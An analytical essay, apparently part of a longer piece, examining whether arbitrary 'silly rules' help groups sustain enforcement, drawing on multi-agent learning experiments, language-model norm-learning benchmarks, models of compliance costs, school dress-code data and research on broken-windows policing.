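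In two games that required cooperation, groups of these agents earned more than groups without the classifier. The number of hits stayed about the same in one game and rose in the other, so the improvement came from a change in how the agents used punishment. To get good at enforcement, agents evidently also have to learn what to punish, which practice at hitting others does not teach.

Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop the classifier from learning partway through training. When they let it continue in one of the games, the group's earnings rose early and then fell. One possible reason is that agents stopped the forbidden behaviour, so the classifier received no more examples of it and stopped classifying it as forbidden. Another is that agents still sometimes hit cooperative neighbours by accident, and the classifier learned to classify cooperation as punishable. The researchers could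 not establish which explanation, if either, was right.

If forgetting was the cause, practice in enforcement might have a continuing value that the berry experiment does not capture. A group that obeys its important rules perfectly never has to enforce them, and a harmless rule that people sometimes break would keep its members in the habit. But this would preserve only the general ability to punish. The classifier would have lost the knowledge that a particular behaviour was forbidden, and enforcing a dress code would not preserve the knowledge of which berry is poisonous.

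Better enforcement also helps sustain bad rules. One of the two games had red, green and blue berries, and every agent preferred either red or green. Some groups still settled on growing blue berries and punished anyone who departed from that norm.

### Learners that do not need punishment

The berry agents learned a taboo only by breaking it and experiencing the consequences. Learners that can work out a rule by watching others need skilled enforcers much less. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that assume everyone around them follows a common set of rules and infer those rules from what they see. A newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five of 68 possible rules. It learned most of the five within 300 steps without any punishment, while agents that learn from punishment can need millions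 of steps.

This is consistent with the practice mechanism, but it shows that the need for practice depends heavily on the kind of learner. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave their agents a built-in desire to follow whatever rules they believed in. A group whose members have that desire can keep its rules without ever becoming good at punishing, but a group whose members lack it still has to deter them from breaking the rules.

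The same model also produced silly rules without relying on any benefit from practice in enforcement. When three agents started with no established rules and learned only from one another, they converged on a shared set of rules, many of which had no function. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think this was probably because the agents disliked breaking any rule they believed in, useful or not. So silly rules could be common in human societies even if nobody learned anything by enforcing them.

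Recent work on language models gives some support to the claim that people must learn compliance rule by rule. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed models in simulated cafes, shops and other settings, where each had to infer an arbitrary rule by acting, watching others and seeing who got punished. Claude Opus 5 did best, completing its task without a violation in 55.3% of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0% of tests, but in 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, which suggests that the main difficulty was finding out what the rule was. The models learned most from being punished themselves, less from seeing others punished and hardly anything from watching others obey.

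Li and colleagues then trained a small model on some rules and tested it on similar ones it had not seen. Its success rate was zero before training. Practice in choosing permitted actions raised the rate to 2.0%, while practice in judging whether other agents' actions broke a rule left it at zero. Training in both together raised it to 13.7%. If the researchers ran their usual three tests per rule, 13.7% is only seven successes in 51 tests, so the comparison is fragile. Still, this is the result one would expect if learning to comply with one rule does little to help with the next.

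The failure of training in judgement alone does not count against Köster and colleagues' mechanism, which doesn't require an enforcer to become more obedient herself. In the berry world, one agent's skill at punishing makes it easier for the *others* to learn what to avoid. Li and colleagues did not test that effect, because they trained a single newcomer and left the community around it unchanged.

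### Information and practice

The two mechanisms address different kinds of ignorance. In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, members lack only information about how many of the others will punish. A silly rule gives them that information but doesn't make them better at punishing. In the berry world, agents don't know what is forbidden or even that punishing can bring a reward. A silly rule gives them practice, which makes them better at enforcement.

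Practice in enforcement should matter more for children, or for the members of a new organisation whose methods of discipline nobody has used before, than for experienced adults. An experienced adult who moves to a new town already knows how to show disapproval, so practice would add little. She doesn't know whether her neighbours will back her up, but she could find out by watching how they treat someone who breaks a minor rule of dress. Even for children, the berry experiment is an imperfect guide, because all 12 of its agents began as novices, while children usually grow up among adults who can already enforce the rules.

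Neither mechanism gives a settled group much reason to keep its silly rules. The 2018 simulations showed this for the information mechanism, and in the berry experiment the measured advantage had disappeared by the last four periods of training. A defender of silly rules therefore has to show that members keep facing new doubts about enforcement, or that enough new members keep arriving who haven't learned to enforce rules.

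The mechanisms differ most when everybody obeys a rule. The rule can still give information, because punishers in the 2018 model signal even when nobody breaks it, but it gives no practice in enforcement. Berry agents can practice enforcement only after someone has eaten a forbidden berry, so a taboo on a food that nobody would eat anyway would not teach the group how to enforce rules.

This makes the practice argument hard to combine with the idea that silly rules burden no one. Some violations come from ignorance, as in the berry world, where the harmless forbidden berry was worth no more than any other. But these violations become rarer as learners find out what is forbidden. After that, a rule provides regular practice only if people are tempted to break it, which generally means that they lose something by obeying. Each time an agent practises enforcement successfully, a violator also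 loses 35 points.

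## Who pays for a costless rule

Premise (3) is that silly rules impose only small losses. A rule can take little to enforce but a lot to obey, so whether the premise holds depends on whose losses are included. The 2018 model includes only punishers' losses, while the 2022 model includes everyone's, but in a setting where people lose almost nothing by obeying the silly rule.

### Five costs

A silly rule can leave people worse off in five ways. A bystander loses something by signalling that she will punish violations, and may lose more when she has to punish one. The target, if he obeys, loses whatever he would have gained by doing as he liked. If he breaks the rule, punishment may leave him worse off. Bystanders also sometimes punish a person who has not broken any rule.

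| Cost | Who bears it | 2018 model | 2022 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling | Bystander | c in every interaction | None |
| Punishing | Bystander | None, because nobody has to punish | 20 points per hit, more than repaid if the hit is correct |
| Compliance | Target | None, because targets are outside the group | One type of berry fewer to eat |
| Being punished | Target | None | 35 points |
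| Being punished by mistake | Anyone | None | 35 points |

In their introduction, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say they will consider the case in which "following and punishing silly rules is costly", but their simulations vary only the signalling cost. Because targets are not members of the group, the model assumes they lose nothing by obeying the rule. Yet a target in the model breaks the rule whenever the bystander is a non-punisher, which makes sense only if he gains something by breaking it, and so loses something by obeying.

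In the berry world, Köster and colleagues tested a silly taboo that agents can lose only a little by obeying. It rules out one of 23 harmless types of berry, all plentiful and worth 4 points each, so an agent that obeys usually just walks on to the next berry. An agent that breaks the taboo can lose 35 points, almost nine berries' worth.

In their 2020 preprint, Köster and colleagues came closer to varying the compliance cost. They reasoned that a silly taboo brings a dead-weight loss through unnecessary punishment, so it should be worth having mainly when the poison is hard to identify. They ran the experiment with 16, 20, 24 and 28 types of berry. The advantage of the silly taboo depended on the number of types (p = 0.04) and tended to be larger with more types, though it did not rise steadily. They attribute this to the harder learning problem. But a taboo on one type also removes a smaller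 share of the food when there are more types, so the lower compliance cost would also increase the taboo's advantage. The learning explanation is more likely because food was so plentiful. Neither version of the study tested the effect of compliance cost directly, which would mean raising the value of the forbidden harmless berry above that of the others until the group no longer gained from the taboo.

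One result in the preprint, on mistaken punishment, favours silly rules. Some populations with only the important rule learned to stop punishing innocent agents but later relapsed, while populations that also had the silly rule did not relapse. Köster and colleagues note that such instability is common in this kind of learning, so the difference may not reflect anything about norms. It may also not apply to people. The berry agents could see a mark on every violator, but people have to judge for themselves whether someone has broken a rule, and more rules give them more chances to judge wrongly.

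Compliance costs are also hard to infer from behaviour. Awá men spend hours making surplus arrows, but if arrow-making is part of who they are, as González Ruibal, Hernando and Politis concluded, they lose less than the hours suggest and may lose nothing. The same rule could be a heavy burden for someone to whom arrow-making doesn't mean this. The compliance cost, k, should therefore represent a particular target's net loss from obeying, including what obeying means to him.

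### The break-even point

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not calculate how large k could be before silly rules stopped being worthwhile, but a small extension of their model makes this possible. Suppose that group members take turns as the target, and that a target loses k each time he obeys a silly rule.

At a density of 0.9, there are nine silly interactions for every important one. Targets obey only when the bystander is a punisher, so if 60% of members are punishers, targets obey silly rules 5.4 times per important interaction. The victim of the important interaction gains 0.2R on average. The members as a whole come out ahead only if 5.4k is less than 0.2R, which means that k must be below about 0.037R. For any share of punishers θ above one half and any density d, the condition is:

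k < (2θ − 1)(1 − d)R / (θd)

With the same share of punishers, the limit falls as the density of silly rules rises, from 0.33R at a density of 0.5 to 0.018R at 0.95 and 0.003R at 0.99.

Suppose a silly rule takes an hour to obey. At a density of 0.9, the rule uses up the group's whole gain unless R is worth more than 27 hours of work. A rule that takes an hour every day might fail this test, though typing "best regards" at the end of an email easily passes it.

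Signalling lowers the limit a little further. On average, 1.2 of the two members in each interaction are punishers, so at a density of 0.9 the group loses 12c to signalling for each important interaction. At the adaptability test's signalling cost of 0.0005, this loss is 0.006R, which lowers the limit from 0.037R to 0.036R. At that setting, the cost the model omits could matter far more than the signalling cost.

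These limits are still too high because they are calculated as if silly rules produced the entire benefit of belonging to the group. Silly rules only make it more likely that a worthwhile group survives and keeps its members; they do not themselves protect victims. If the group would have kept half as many members without silly rules, half of the benefit would have existed anyway, and the limit drops to about 0.019R. If silly rules raise membership by only a tenth, it drops to about 0.003R. If the group would have kept all its members anyway, any compliance cost is a pure loss.

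The calculation is rough because it assumes every target loses the same amount and ignores the effect of k on members' decisions to leave. Including that effect would probably make silly rules look worse, since a burden on members gives them a reason to leave. But the calculation does show that when a group has many silly rules, each must impose very little burden to count as "cheap", because rules that seem trivial individually can together impose a burden larger than the benefit.

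There is some reason to expect most silly rules to cost little to follow. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) suggests that norms about fashion or greetings spread more easily than norms of generosity or protest because they cost less to follow. The paper offers this as an intuition and adds that the cost depends on both the social context and what the norm requires. If the intuition is right, premise (3) may hold for the typical silly rule but fail for particular ones.

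Wynn and colleagues cite experiments in which preschoolers copied useless actions less often when copying was costly. The language-model agents in their study did not become selective in this way. The researchers limited a newcomer's answers to 200 words and surrounded it with agents that had long-winded habits nobody enforced, such as writing a sonnet before answering. In most setups the newcomer kept copying these habits, and its accuracy and compliance with the real norm fell steeply. A group of such agents could not be relied on to abandon costly rules.

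### Information runs out but compliance does not

A member who already knows roughly how many punishers there are learns little from meeting another, but the target loses as much the hundredth time he obeys as he did the first.

The table extends the earlier example of a member with shaken confidence, whose beliefs start at 1.2:0.8. She watches the average number of silly interactions that occur before the first important one, then decides permanently whether to stay. The third column gives her expected gain from this information for each later important interaction in which she is the victim. The last column gives the targets' expected loss from obeying while she watches.

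| Density | Silly interactions watched | Value of the information | Cost to targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.08R | 0.6k |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.14R | 5.4k |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.15R | 11.4k |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.16R | 59.4k |

Perfect information would be worth about 0.16R to her, so one observation provides half of the possible gain. Going from nine observations to 99 adds less than 0.02R but requires targets to obey eleven times as often. Targets must also keep obeying for as long as the rule lasts, even though she needs to learn the answer only once unless something lowers her confidence again.

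*The Law of Large Demand for Information* (Moscarini and Smith, 2002) shows the same pattern in more general settings. When a decision-maker has finitely many options and the world can be in finitely many states, the value of one more signal eventually falls exponentially. The share of punishers can take any value between 0 and 1, so here the value of another signal falls more slowly, but still steeply.

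The returns to information may not diminish at first. In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that the first small amount may be worth nothing, because it may be too little to change anyone's decision. Whitmeyer (2024) replies in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that this depends on how one measures the amount, and that returns diminish from the start on a natural measure. For silly rules, the relevant measure is the number of interactions, because that determines how often targets have to obey.

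On that measure, the exception applies to settled groups. A member whose beliefs stand at 30:20 would have to meet 11 non-punishers in a row before her estimate fell below one half. Nine silly interactions could not make her leave, so they have no value for a decision made immediately afterwards, even though the targets in them still had to obey.

Silly rules are comparable to insurance. People sensibly pay premiums in years when their house does not burn down, and a group has to invent a dress code and get everyone used to it before a crisis comes. So the harm to targets in calm times does not by itself show that silly rules do more harm than good. But premiums have to be in proportion to the risk. If serious doubt about enforcement arises once in a generation, even a small daily burden on targets is likely to add up to more harm than the rules prevent.

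### The dominance argument

A dress code could require people to wear a heavy wool coat in public all year round, or it could require a coloured ribbon on the sleeve. If the two rules applied equally often, and violations were equally easy to spot and would be punished by the same bystanders, both rules would lead to the same signals, beliefs and decisions about whether to stay in the 2018 model. The only difference is that the coat would make people too hot, so the ribbon is better for targets and no worse for anyone else.

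The dominance argument applies to any costly silly rule if the cost to targets conveys no information. In the 2018 model it conveys none by construction, because punishers signal before anyone obeys or disobeys. (Some theories hold that a costly act is informative because it is costly, and the argument would not apply to a rule that worked that way.) The model can therefore support having silly rules, but not choosing a costly one when a less costly one would be equally visible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues seem to accept something close to this. They write that when complying with every rule would be very costly, an AI system should prioritize the important rules and compromise on the silly ones.

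A defender of the coat can answer that groups do not choose their rules freely. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) say that changing an entrenched norm is a difficult collective action problem, since nobody wants to be the first to break it. They add that some arbitrary norms do material harm and persist because of historical accident or entrenched power. *Estimating Social Norm Complementarities* (2026) refers to models in which a harmful norm can survive because people conform to one another, even if they have little reason to value it.

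The silly-rules argument itself strengthens this answer. If people stop punishing those who go without a coat, onlookers may conclude that enforcement in general is breaking down, when the group is only changing its dress code. Abolishing a silly rule could therefore cause the kind of unfounded doubt that silly rules are supposed to protect against.

This is a real drawback of reform, but it is temporary, whereas the coat is a burden every day. A clear announcement can also reduce it. If a public source like the Icelandic law speaker declares that coats are now optional, members have no reason to treat a bystander's silence about a missing coat as a sign of weakness. Change is also sometimes quicker than people expect. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority reached about a quarter of the group. The difficulty of reform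 explains why costly silly rules last, and may justify replacing them carefully, but it does not make the coat a better rule than the ribbon or support introducing a new costly rule.

A different reply disputes that the ribbon would work as well. If wearing it is no trouble, everyone will wear it. Let p be the probability the target assigns to the bystander punishing him if he disobeys, and let s be what he would lose if she did. He obeys if k, the burden of obeying, is less than p times s. If k is zero, he obeys even when he thinks the chance of punishment is only one in a hundred. Onlookers then learn almost nothing from his obedience about how many people would punish, and bystanders never get to show what they would do.

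The 2018 model avoids this problem because its signals are automatic, but real bystanders show their willingness to punish mostly by reacting to violations, and they also need violations to practice enforcement. So a silly rule that is costless to follow would probably not work as either version of the argument claims, except when people break it through ignorance or forgetfulness.

This reply succeeds against the strictest reading of premise (3). Some burden on targets may be necessary, and "cheap" cannot always mean free. But the reply justifies only a small burden. The rule has to be annoying enough that somebody occasionally breaks it, and a ribbon that is fiddly to pin on may be enough. Newcomers who don't know the rule and people in a hurry will also break it, even if obeying it isn't much of a burden.

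Raising the compliance cost beyond that point also raises the other costs. A target will keep obeying only if the sanction, s, is larger than the compliance cost, k, divided by p. If he expects six bystanders in ten to punish, the sanction has to be at least 1.7 times as bad as obeying. A group that replaces its ribbons with heavy coats therefore needs harsher punishments, which will also fall on the people it punishes by mistake.

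### Who the targets are

The break-even calculation assumed that members take turns being the target. But many real silly rules apply to only some members, or are much harder for some to follow than for others. Everyone who sees such a rule enforced gets the information, but only the people bound by it have to obey.

Suppose k is 0.01R, well below the limit, and follow the group long enough for each member to be the victim in one important interaction. At a density of 0.9, each member gains 0.2R as a victim and loses an average of 0.054R by obeying silly rules, for an average net gain of 0.146R. Now suppose the silly rules bind only a tenth of the members. The total amount of obeying is the same, so each person in that tenth loses 0.54R. Even with the 0.2R they gain as victims, they are 0.34R worse off than if they had stayed out of the group. The other nine tenths keep their full 0.2R. The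 average is still 0.146R, so a researcher who looked only at the average could not tell the two groups apart.

For the people bound by the rules, the limit on k is proportional to their share of the group. It is 0.037R when the rules bind everyone and 0.0037R when they bind one member in ten.

Neither model can detect a loss that falls on only a few people. In the 2018 model, a group can survive however much its targets lose. If targets were members who could leave freely, a badly treated minority would go, and the rule would have no one left to bind. If they cannot leave, the rule can last indefinitely, because enforcement depends on the bystanders, who lose nothing from what the rule requires. In the 2022 model, every agent is subject to the same taboo and has the same use for the forbidden berry. Köster and colleagues report the group's total earnings, which is reasonable when all members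 are in the same position but would hide a loss that fell on only a few. Future versions could easily include separate figures for the worst-off agents. Those figures would not settle the moral question of whether it is fair to make a minority bear such a loss for the benefit of the rest.

School dress codes show that a rule can burden some students heavily and others not at all. Nearly all public school districts in the United States have one. Districts often justify the codes on grounds of safety, although many of the restrictions look silly in the technical sense. *K-12 Education* (2022), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that districts restrict clothes typically worn by girls, such as skirts and leggings, more often than those typically worn by boys. According to *Girls and students of color are unfairly targeted by school dress codes*, a report on the study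 in The Columbian, about 90% of the codes prohibit items associated with girls, while about 69% prohibit items associated with boys. Most codes also regulate hair and head coverings, and researchers and district officials told GAO that these rules may burden Black students and members of some religions more than others.

Sanctions can be uneven too. GAO found that more than four in five predominantly Black schools enforce a strict dress code, compared with about a third of predominantly White schools. Schools with strict enforcement also had higher rates of discipline that removes students from class. This is a correlation, and these schools may be stricter about everything. But missing lessons is a substantial loss, and it makes the total burden of a dress code much larger than the inconvenience of changing clothes.

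The same pattern may hold for norms in general. *Gender bias in cultural tightness across the 50 US states* (Qin, Chua and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 15,425 people on whether norms in their state constrain women more than men. The average across states was 3.85 on a scale from 1 to 6, where 3.5 is neutral. The difference is modest, and it reflects what people recruited online believe about norms rather than how much norms actually burden them. The survey also covered norms of every kind, including useful ones. Still, the paper cites a study of the financial advice industry in which women were 20% more likely than men to lose their jobs after misconduct and 30% less likely to find new ones. If punishment for breaking silly rules differs in a similar way, two people with the same compliance cost can still stand to lose very different amounts for breaking the same rule.

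## Whether enforcing one rule is evidence about another

Even if a silly rule imposes little burden, it helps a group only if premise (2) is true, meaning that people's reactions to silly violations indicate how they would react to important ones. This is always true in the 2018 model, because each bystander punishes either every violation or none. But real people can be strict about some rules and lenient about others. For example, a man who scolds his neighbour for going bareheaded may do nothing when he sees someone being beaten.

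### When the link is loose

This example, which is not from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, shows how much depends on the link between enforcing one rule and enforcing another. A trader is deciding whether to do business in front of a particular bystander. Trading earns her R if he would punish a cheat and loses her R if he would not. She gets 0 if she walks away. She believes that 60% of people punish cheating and that 60% punish breaches of the dress code. Before deciding, she sees how this bystander reacts to a bare head, which breaks the dress code.

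What she learns depends on the correlation, ρ (rho), between punishing bare heads and punishing cheats, which is 1 if exactly the same people do both and 0 if the two habits are unrelated. The chance that the bystander would punish a cheat is 0.6 + 0.4ρ if he punishes the bare head and 0.6(1 − ρ) if he ignores it.

| Correlation | Would punish a cheat, if he punished the bare head | Would punish a cheat, if he ignored it | Value of watching him |
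|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.40R |
| 0.5 | 80% | 30% | 0.16R |
| 0.2 | 68% | 48% | 0.02R |
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The last column compares what she can expect after watching him with the 0.2R she could expect without watching. The first row corresponds to the 2018 model. Halving the correlation reduces the value of watching by more than half. Below a correlation of one sixth, watching has no value, because even a bystander who ignores the bare head is still more likely than not to punish a cheat, so she would trade whatever he did.

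If enforcement of silly rules is only weakly linked to enforcement of important ones, silly rules are less useful, and they can do harm if people think the link is stronger than it is. Suppose 80% of a group punish breaches of the dress code and only 40% punish violence. A member who learns as in the 2018 model keeps a single tally of punishers, whatever rule they enforce. With no silly rules, her estimate would eventually settle at 0.4 and she would leave. If silly rules govern a fraction d of interactions (their density), it settles at 0.4 + 0.4d. When d is more than a quarter, the estimate is above one half, and she stays in a group that does not protect her. At a density of 0.9 the estimate settles at 0.76, and further observations make her more confident in it even though it is wrong about violence.

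If she kept separate tallies of how often people enforce the dress code and the rule against violence, she would learn nothing about violence from the dress code. She could instead find out how closely enforcement of the two rules is correlated, but she would have to see how the same people react to violations of both. That would expose her to some of the dangerous interactions that silly rules were supposed to help her avoid.

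### What people learn from watching others punish

People seem to carry lessons about punishment from one norm to another, though the measured effect is small. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, 314 adults in Quebec read descriptions of 17 everyday violations, such as a parent swearing at a daycare centre. For each one, they chose whether to do nothing, gossip about the violator, avoid the violator in future or confront the violator with a derogatory remark. They then saw how earlier participants had reacted to 22 different violations. The researchers had picked these reactions so that 15 of the 22 were the same kind, either gossip, avoidance or confrontation depending on the participant. Finally, participants judged the first 17 violations again.

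Since the two sets of violations were different, participants could not simply copy what they had seen. Among those who had seen mostly gossip, the estimated chance of choosing gossip rose from 2.6% to 6.0%. Avoidance rose from 1.2% to 2.7% among those who had seen mostly avoidance, and confrontation rose from 1.0% to 1.6% among those who had seen mostly confrontation. Gossip rose by only about one percentage point in the groups that had seen mostly something else, so participants had picked up the particular reaction they saw. This was less clear for avoidance and confrontation, because in each case the rise was significantly larger than in one comparison group but not the other.

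These changes are small, and participants initially chose to do nothing 73% of the time. Of the 314 participants, 293 were women. No group saw mostly inaction, so some of the general increase in punishment may have come from answering the same questions twice. The study also measured what participants would do themselves, while premise (2) requires that people correctly predict what *others* will do about a much more serious violation.

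The 2018 model also assumes that a punisher acts from a fixed disposition. But Li, Molleman and van Dolder found in *Do descriptive social norms drive peer punishment?* (2021) that many people's willingness to punish depends on what others do. In their game, paired participants could cooperate or take advantage of each other, then pay to punish a partner who had taken advantage. In one experiment, 501 Americans stated how heavily they would punish at each possible level of punishment in an unrelated group. Just over half punished at all. Of these, 45.5% punished more heavily the more the other group did, and 32.4% punished equally whatever the other group did.

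When someone who follows his neighbours punishes a person for going bareheaded, an onlooker learns mainly that people there punish bareheadedness. Whether the punisher would also punish a thief depends on what he thinks his neighbours do about thieves. Some people also enforce rules they privately reject, which makes enforcing one rule even weaker evidence about enforcing another. The researchers left open whether people who follow others in one setting also do so in another.

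### Strict and lenient countries

If strictness were a general trait, countries that respond harshly to harmless oddities would also respond harshly to selfishness. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues surveyed 22,863 people, most of them students, for *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (2021). Participants watched an animation of someone depleting a common resource and read about four people whose behaviour was merely out of place, such as one who listened to music through headphones at a funeral. For each case, they rated how appropriate it would be to make an angry remark, gossip about the person, avoid the person or do nothing.

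A country's rating of a sanction for depleting the resource was close to its average rating of that sanction across all five cases. The correlation was 0.92 for gossip, 0.79 for angry remarks and 0.66 for avoidance. These figures are somewhat inflated because the average includes the resource case, but Eriksson and colleagues also found that ratings were generally consistent across scenarios. So people seem to apply the same ideas about *how* to punish across quite different norms.

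The correlation for doing nothing was only 0.29. This figure is more relevant because premise (2) is mainly about *whether* people will punish, and it suggests a much weaker link. The survey also compares countries, not individuals. Even a perfect correlation between countries would not show that the person who objects to headphones at a funeral is the person who would confront a thief.

Countries that rated gossip as more appropriate tended to rate physical confrontation as less appropriate, so approval of one sanction did not imply approval of another. The correlation was −0.72, though the researchers' method of standardising the ratings exaggerates this a little. A visitor who hears villagers gossiping about his clothes can reasonably infer that they would gossip about a thief, but not that they would stop one.

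Psychologists call a culture tight if it has many strong norms and tolerates little deviation from them, and loose otherwise. These terms describe strictness as a single property of a society, which is roughly what premise (2) requires. In the survey, people in tighter countries rated physical confrontation (r = 0.50) and avoidance (r = 0.37) as more appropriate, and doing nothing as less appropriate (r = −0.30). But tightness had no clear relation to ratings of angry remarks (r = −0.05) or gossip (r = −0.16), the sanctions most like those that enforce a dress code. Tightness is also hard to separate from other differences between countries, and median income and gender equality predicted the ratings better overall.

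One result does favour premise (2). In nearly every country, the worse people thought a violation was, the more appropriate they thought punishment was. Someone who objects to headphones at a funeral should therefore object even more to theft and be more willing to act against it, provided that doing so is no more dangerous.

### Broken windows policing as an analogy

Police forces have tried to prevent serious crime by dealing with minor disorder, and researchers have studied the results for decades. The idea comes from a 1982 magazine article by James Q. Wilson and George Kelling. According to *Disorder policing to reduce crime* (Braga, Schnell and Welsh, 2024), Wilson and Kelling argued that graffiti, public drinking and abandoned buildings make residents afraid. Residents then withdraw and stop keeping one another's behaviour in check, and offenders move in. The idea is called broken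 windows theory because a broken window is a sign that nobody is in control.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not cite this work, so broken windows policing is only an analogy for silly rules. It differs from their model in two main ways. Many of the minor rules are not silly, because breaking a window or dumping rubbish materially harms other people, and the enforcers are paid police officers, not bystanders. The second difference should make premise (2) more plausible, since the same police force deals with both public drinking and robbery.

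The theory contains two claims that people often treat as one: that visible disorder makes people behave worse, and that punishing minor offenders reduces serious crime. The first could be true and the second false, because a city can paint over graffiti without arresting anyone.

### Whether disorder changes behaviour

The best-known evidence for the first claim is a set of six field experiments in the Netherlands, which Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008) report in *The Spreading of Disorder*. In each one, they arranged a public place so that people either could or could not tell that others had broken a rule, then secretly counted how many passers-by broke a different rule.

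| Sign that others had broken a rule | What passers-by could do | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti in an alley | Drop a flyer left on their bicycle | 33% | 69% |
| Bicycles locked to a fence despite a notice | Squeeze through a forbidden gap | 27% | 82% |
| Shopping trolleys not returned | Drop a flyer left on their car | 30% | 58% |
| Sound of illegal fireworks | Drop a flyer left on their bicycle | 52% | 80% |
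| Graffiti on a postbox | Steal an envelope containing €5 | 13% | 27% |
| Litter around a postbox | Steal an envelope containing €5 | 13% | 25% |

The effects on littering and trespassing are large, but the evidence on theft is weaker. Both theft experiments used the same 71 people as their comparison group, and the effect of litter on theft is statistically borderline. Keizer and colleagues report a p-value of 0.047, but the usual two-sided calculation from their test statistic gives about 0.06.

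The experiments show that a breach of one rule can affect whether people obey another. Keizer and colleagues think that seeing a broken rule weakens people's concern to behave properly, so that convenience or gain matters more to them. They doubt that people are drawing conclusions about enforcement, because police in Groningen generally tolerate littering but not theft, so a littered pavement is no reason to expect that a thief will go free.

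If they are right, rules are connected through people's motives rather than through the information that the 2018 model describes. However, their argument is more convincing about police than about bystanders. A littered street may suggest that the neighbours would not object to anything, and the experiments did not ask participants what they expected others to do. Participants also saw only violations and never saw anyone punish a violator, so the experiments cannot show what they would have learned from watching punishment.

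Over longer periods, the evidence that disorder leads to serious crime is mixed. Braga and colleagues cite a Chicago study in which disorder had no significant relation to serious crimes other than robbery, after controlling for poverty, racial composition and how well residents worked together. But an experiment in Philadelphia randomly assigned vacant lots to landscaping, a basic clean-up or no treatment, and shootings fell by almost 7% around landscaped lots and 9% around cleaned ones, compared with untreated lots. The programme did not involve the police or punish anyone, so it supports the first claim but not the second.

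### Whether punishing minor offenders prevents serious crime

New York made the second claim famous. Between 1993 and 2013, its rate of arrests for minor offences rose by 55% and its violent crime rate fell by about 72%. But over the same period the police also introduced other reforms and the economy improved. Studies of how much the arrests contributed to the fall in crime have found everything from a large effect to none.

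Controlled comparisons are more informative. Braga and colleagues found 56 studies of policing aimed at disorder and could combine 54 tests from them. Overall, crime in the treated areas was about 21% lower than in comparison areas, after allowing for earlier levels. (They call this a 26.2% reduction, but by their own formula 26.2% is how much *higher* crime was in the comparison areas.)

The two main styles of policing gave different results. In community problem-solving, police work with residents and other agencies to change the conditions behind a problem, for example by making landlords repair a building. On the same corrected basis, these programmes reduced crime by about 25%. Aggressive order maintenance relies on arrests, summonses and stops for minor offences, so it is much more like enforcing silly rules. Its estimated reduction was about 9%, with a confidence interval from an 8%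 increase to a 23% decrease. The review therefore provides no good evidence that the aggressive style works, but it does not rule out a moderate benefit.

Part of the gap between the styles may come from where police used them. Most of the problem-solving tests took place at crime hot spots, where disorder policing in general tends to do better, but only four of the 19 tests of aggressive policing did. In larger areas the estimated reductions were closer, at about 15% and 9%. Problem-solving programmes also include some arrests, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of punishment.

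A committee of the US National Academies had already reached a similar view. According to the announcement of its findings, *A number of proactive policing practices are successful at reducing crime* (2017), broken windows policing has "little or no impact on crime" when police use it to increase arrests for minor offences. Projects that tackled disorder at particular places reported short-term reductions in crime.

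Of the studies that Braga and colleagues describe, a randomised experiment in three Californian towns comes closest to testing premise (2), because it measured residents' attitudes as well as crime. If people take the enforcement of minor rules as a sign that someone will enforce the serious ones, that enforcement should make them feel safer and more willing to step in themselves. The researchers found no significant effect on crime, fear of crime or collective efficacy (residents' trust in one another and willingness to act for the common good). By contrast, a study in 80 Colombian cities found that more arrests for minor offences reduced crime.

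Even a clear fall in crime would not confirm premise (2), because an arrest takes a possible offender off the street for a while and extra patrols deter robbery directly, whether or not anyone draws conclusions from how police treat public drinking. During one slowdown in proactive policing, complaints of major crimes fell by approximately 3–6%, according to Criminal Legal News' *New Study*. That is some evidence against the second claim, but people may report fewer crimes when the police are less active.

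Enforcement also affects the people it falls on. The best evidence concerns stops of pedestrians, a related tactic that Braga and colleagues exclude from their review because it works mainly by deterring people from carrying guns. Petersen, Weisburd and colleagues reviewed the research in *Police stops to reduce crime* (2023), and three of them summarised the results in *The evidence shows that stop and frisk should not be implemented* (Weisburd, Petersen and Fay, 2024). Stops reduced crime by about 13%, but the people stopped had worse mental and physical health, thought less of the police and reported more delinquency. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of programme evaluations, their odds of physical health problems were 36% higher.

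Some of these differences may reflect whom the police choose to stop. But if stops increase delinquency, enforcing minor rules can make its targets less inclined to obey other rules, the opposite of what a defender of silly rules hopes for. The committee's full report, the National Academies' *Proactive Policing* (2018), also notes that courts and federal investigators have linked "zero tolerance" policing to violations of constitutional rights. The committee thought there was too little research to say whether the strategy causes these violations.

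### When carry-over is likely

Enforcement of a minor rule is better evidence that a serious one will be enforced when the same people enforce both. In Hadfield's example of office email, the colleagues who react to a rude message would also hear about a broken promise. In a city, different people often enforce the two kinds of rule. Passers-by may frown at someone's clothes but leave robbery to the police, so their frowns are very little evidence of how the police will respond.

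The people who need to learn from enforcement must see it and interpret it in the same way. Police stops often fail this test. *A realist review on the police use of stop and search powers* (Agnew-Pauley et al., 2025) cites a survey across the European Union in which 14% of people had been stopped in the past year, most commonly men, young people and minorities. In some countries, more than 80% of ethnic minority respondents attributed their latest stop to ethnic profiling. Someone who believes he was profiled learns how the police treat people like him, but may learn nothing about how they treat people who break rules. Residents who never see a stop learn nothing from it.

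The third condition is that punishing should be about equally risky or burdensome in both cases. Suppose bystanders differ in how much they are willing to lose in order to punish someone, and that these limits are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Confronting a violent man costs 5, so half of them would do it. Scolding someone for a bare head costs 1. A bystander who scolds has shown only that his limit is at least 1, which raises the chance that he would confront the violent man from 50% to 56%. If scolding cost 4, it would raise the chance to 83%. (Both figures would be higher if people were willing to lose more to stop violence than to enforce a dress code, as the survey of 57 countries suggests they might be.)

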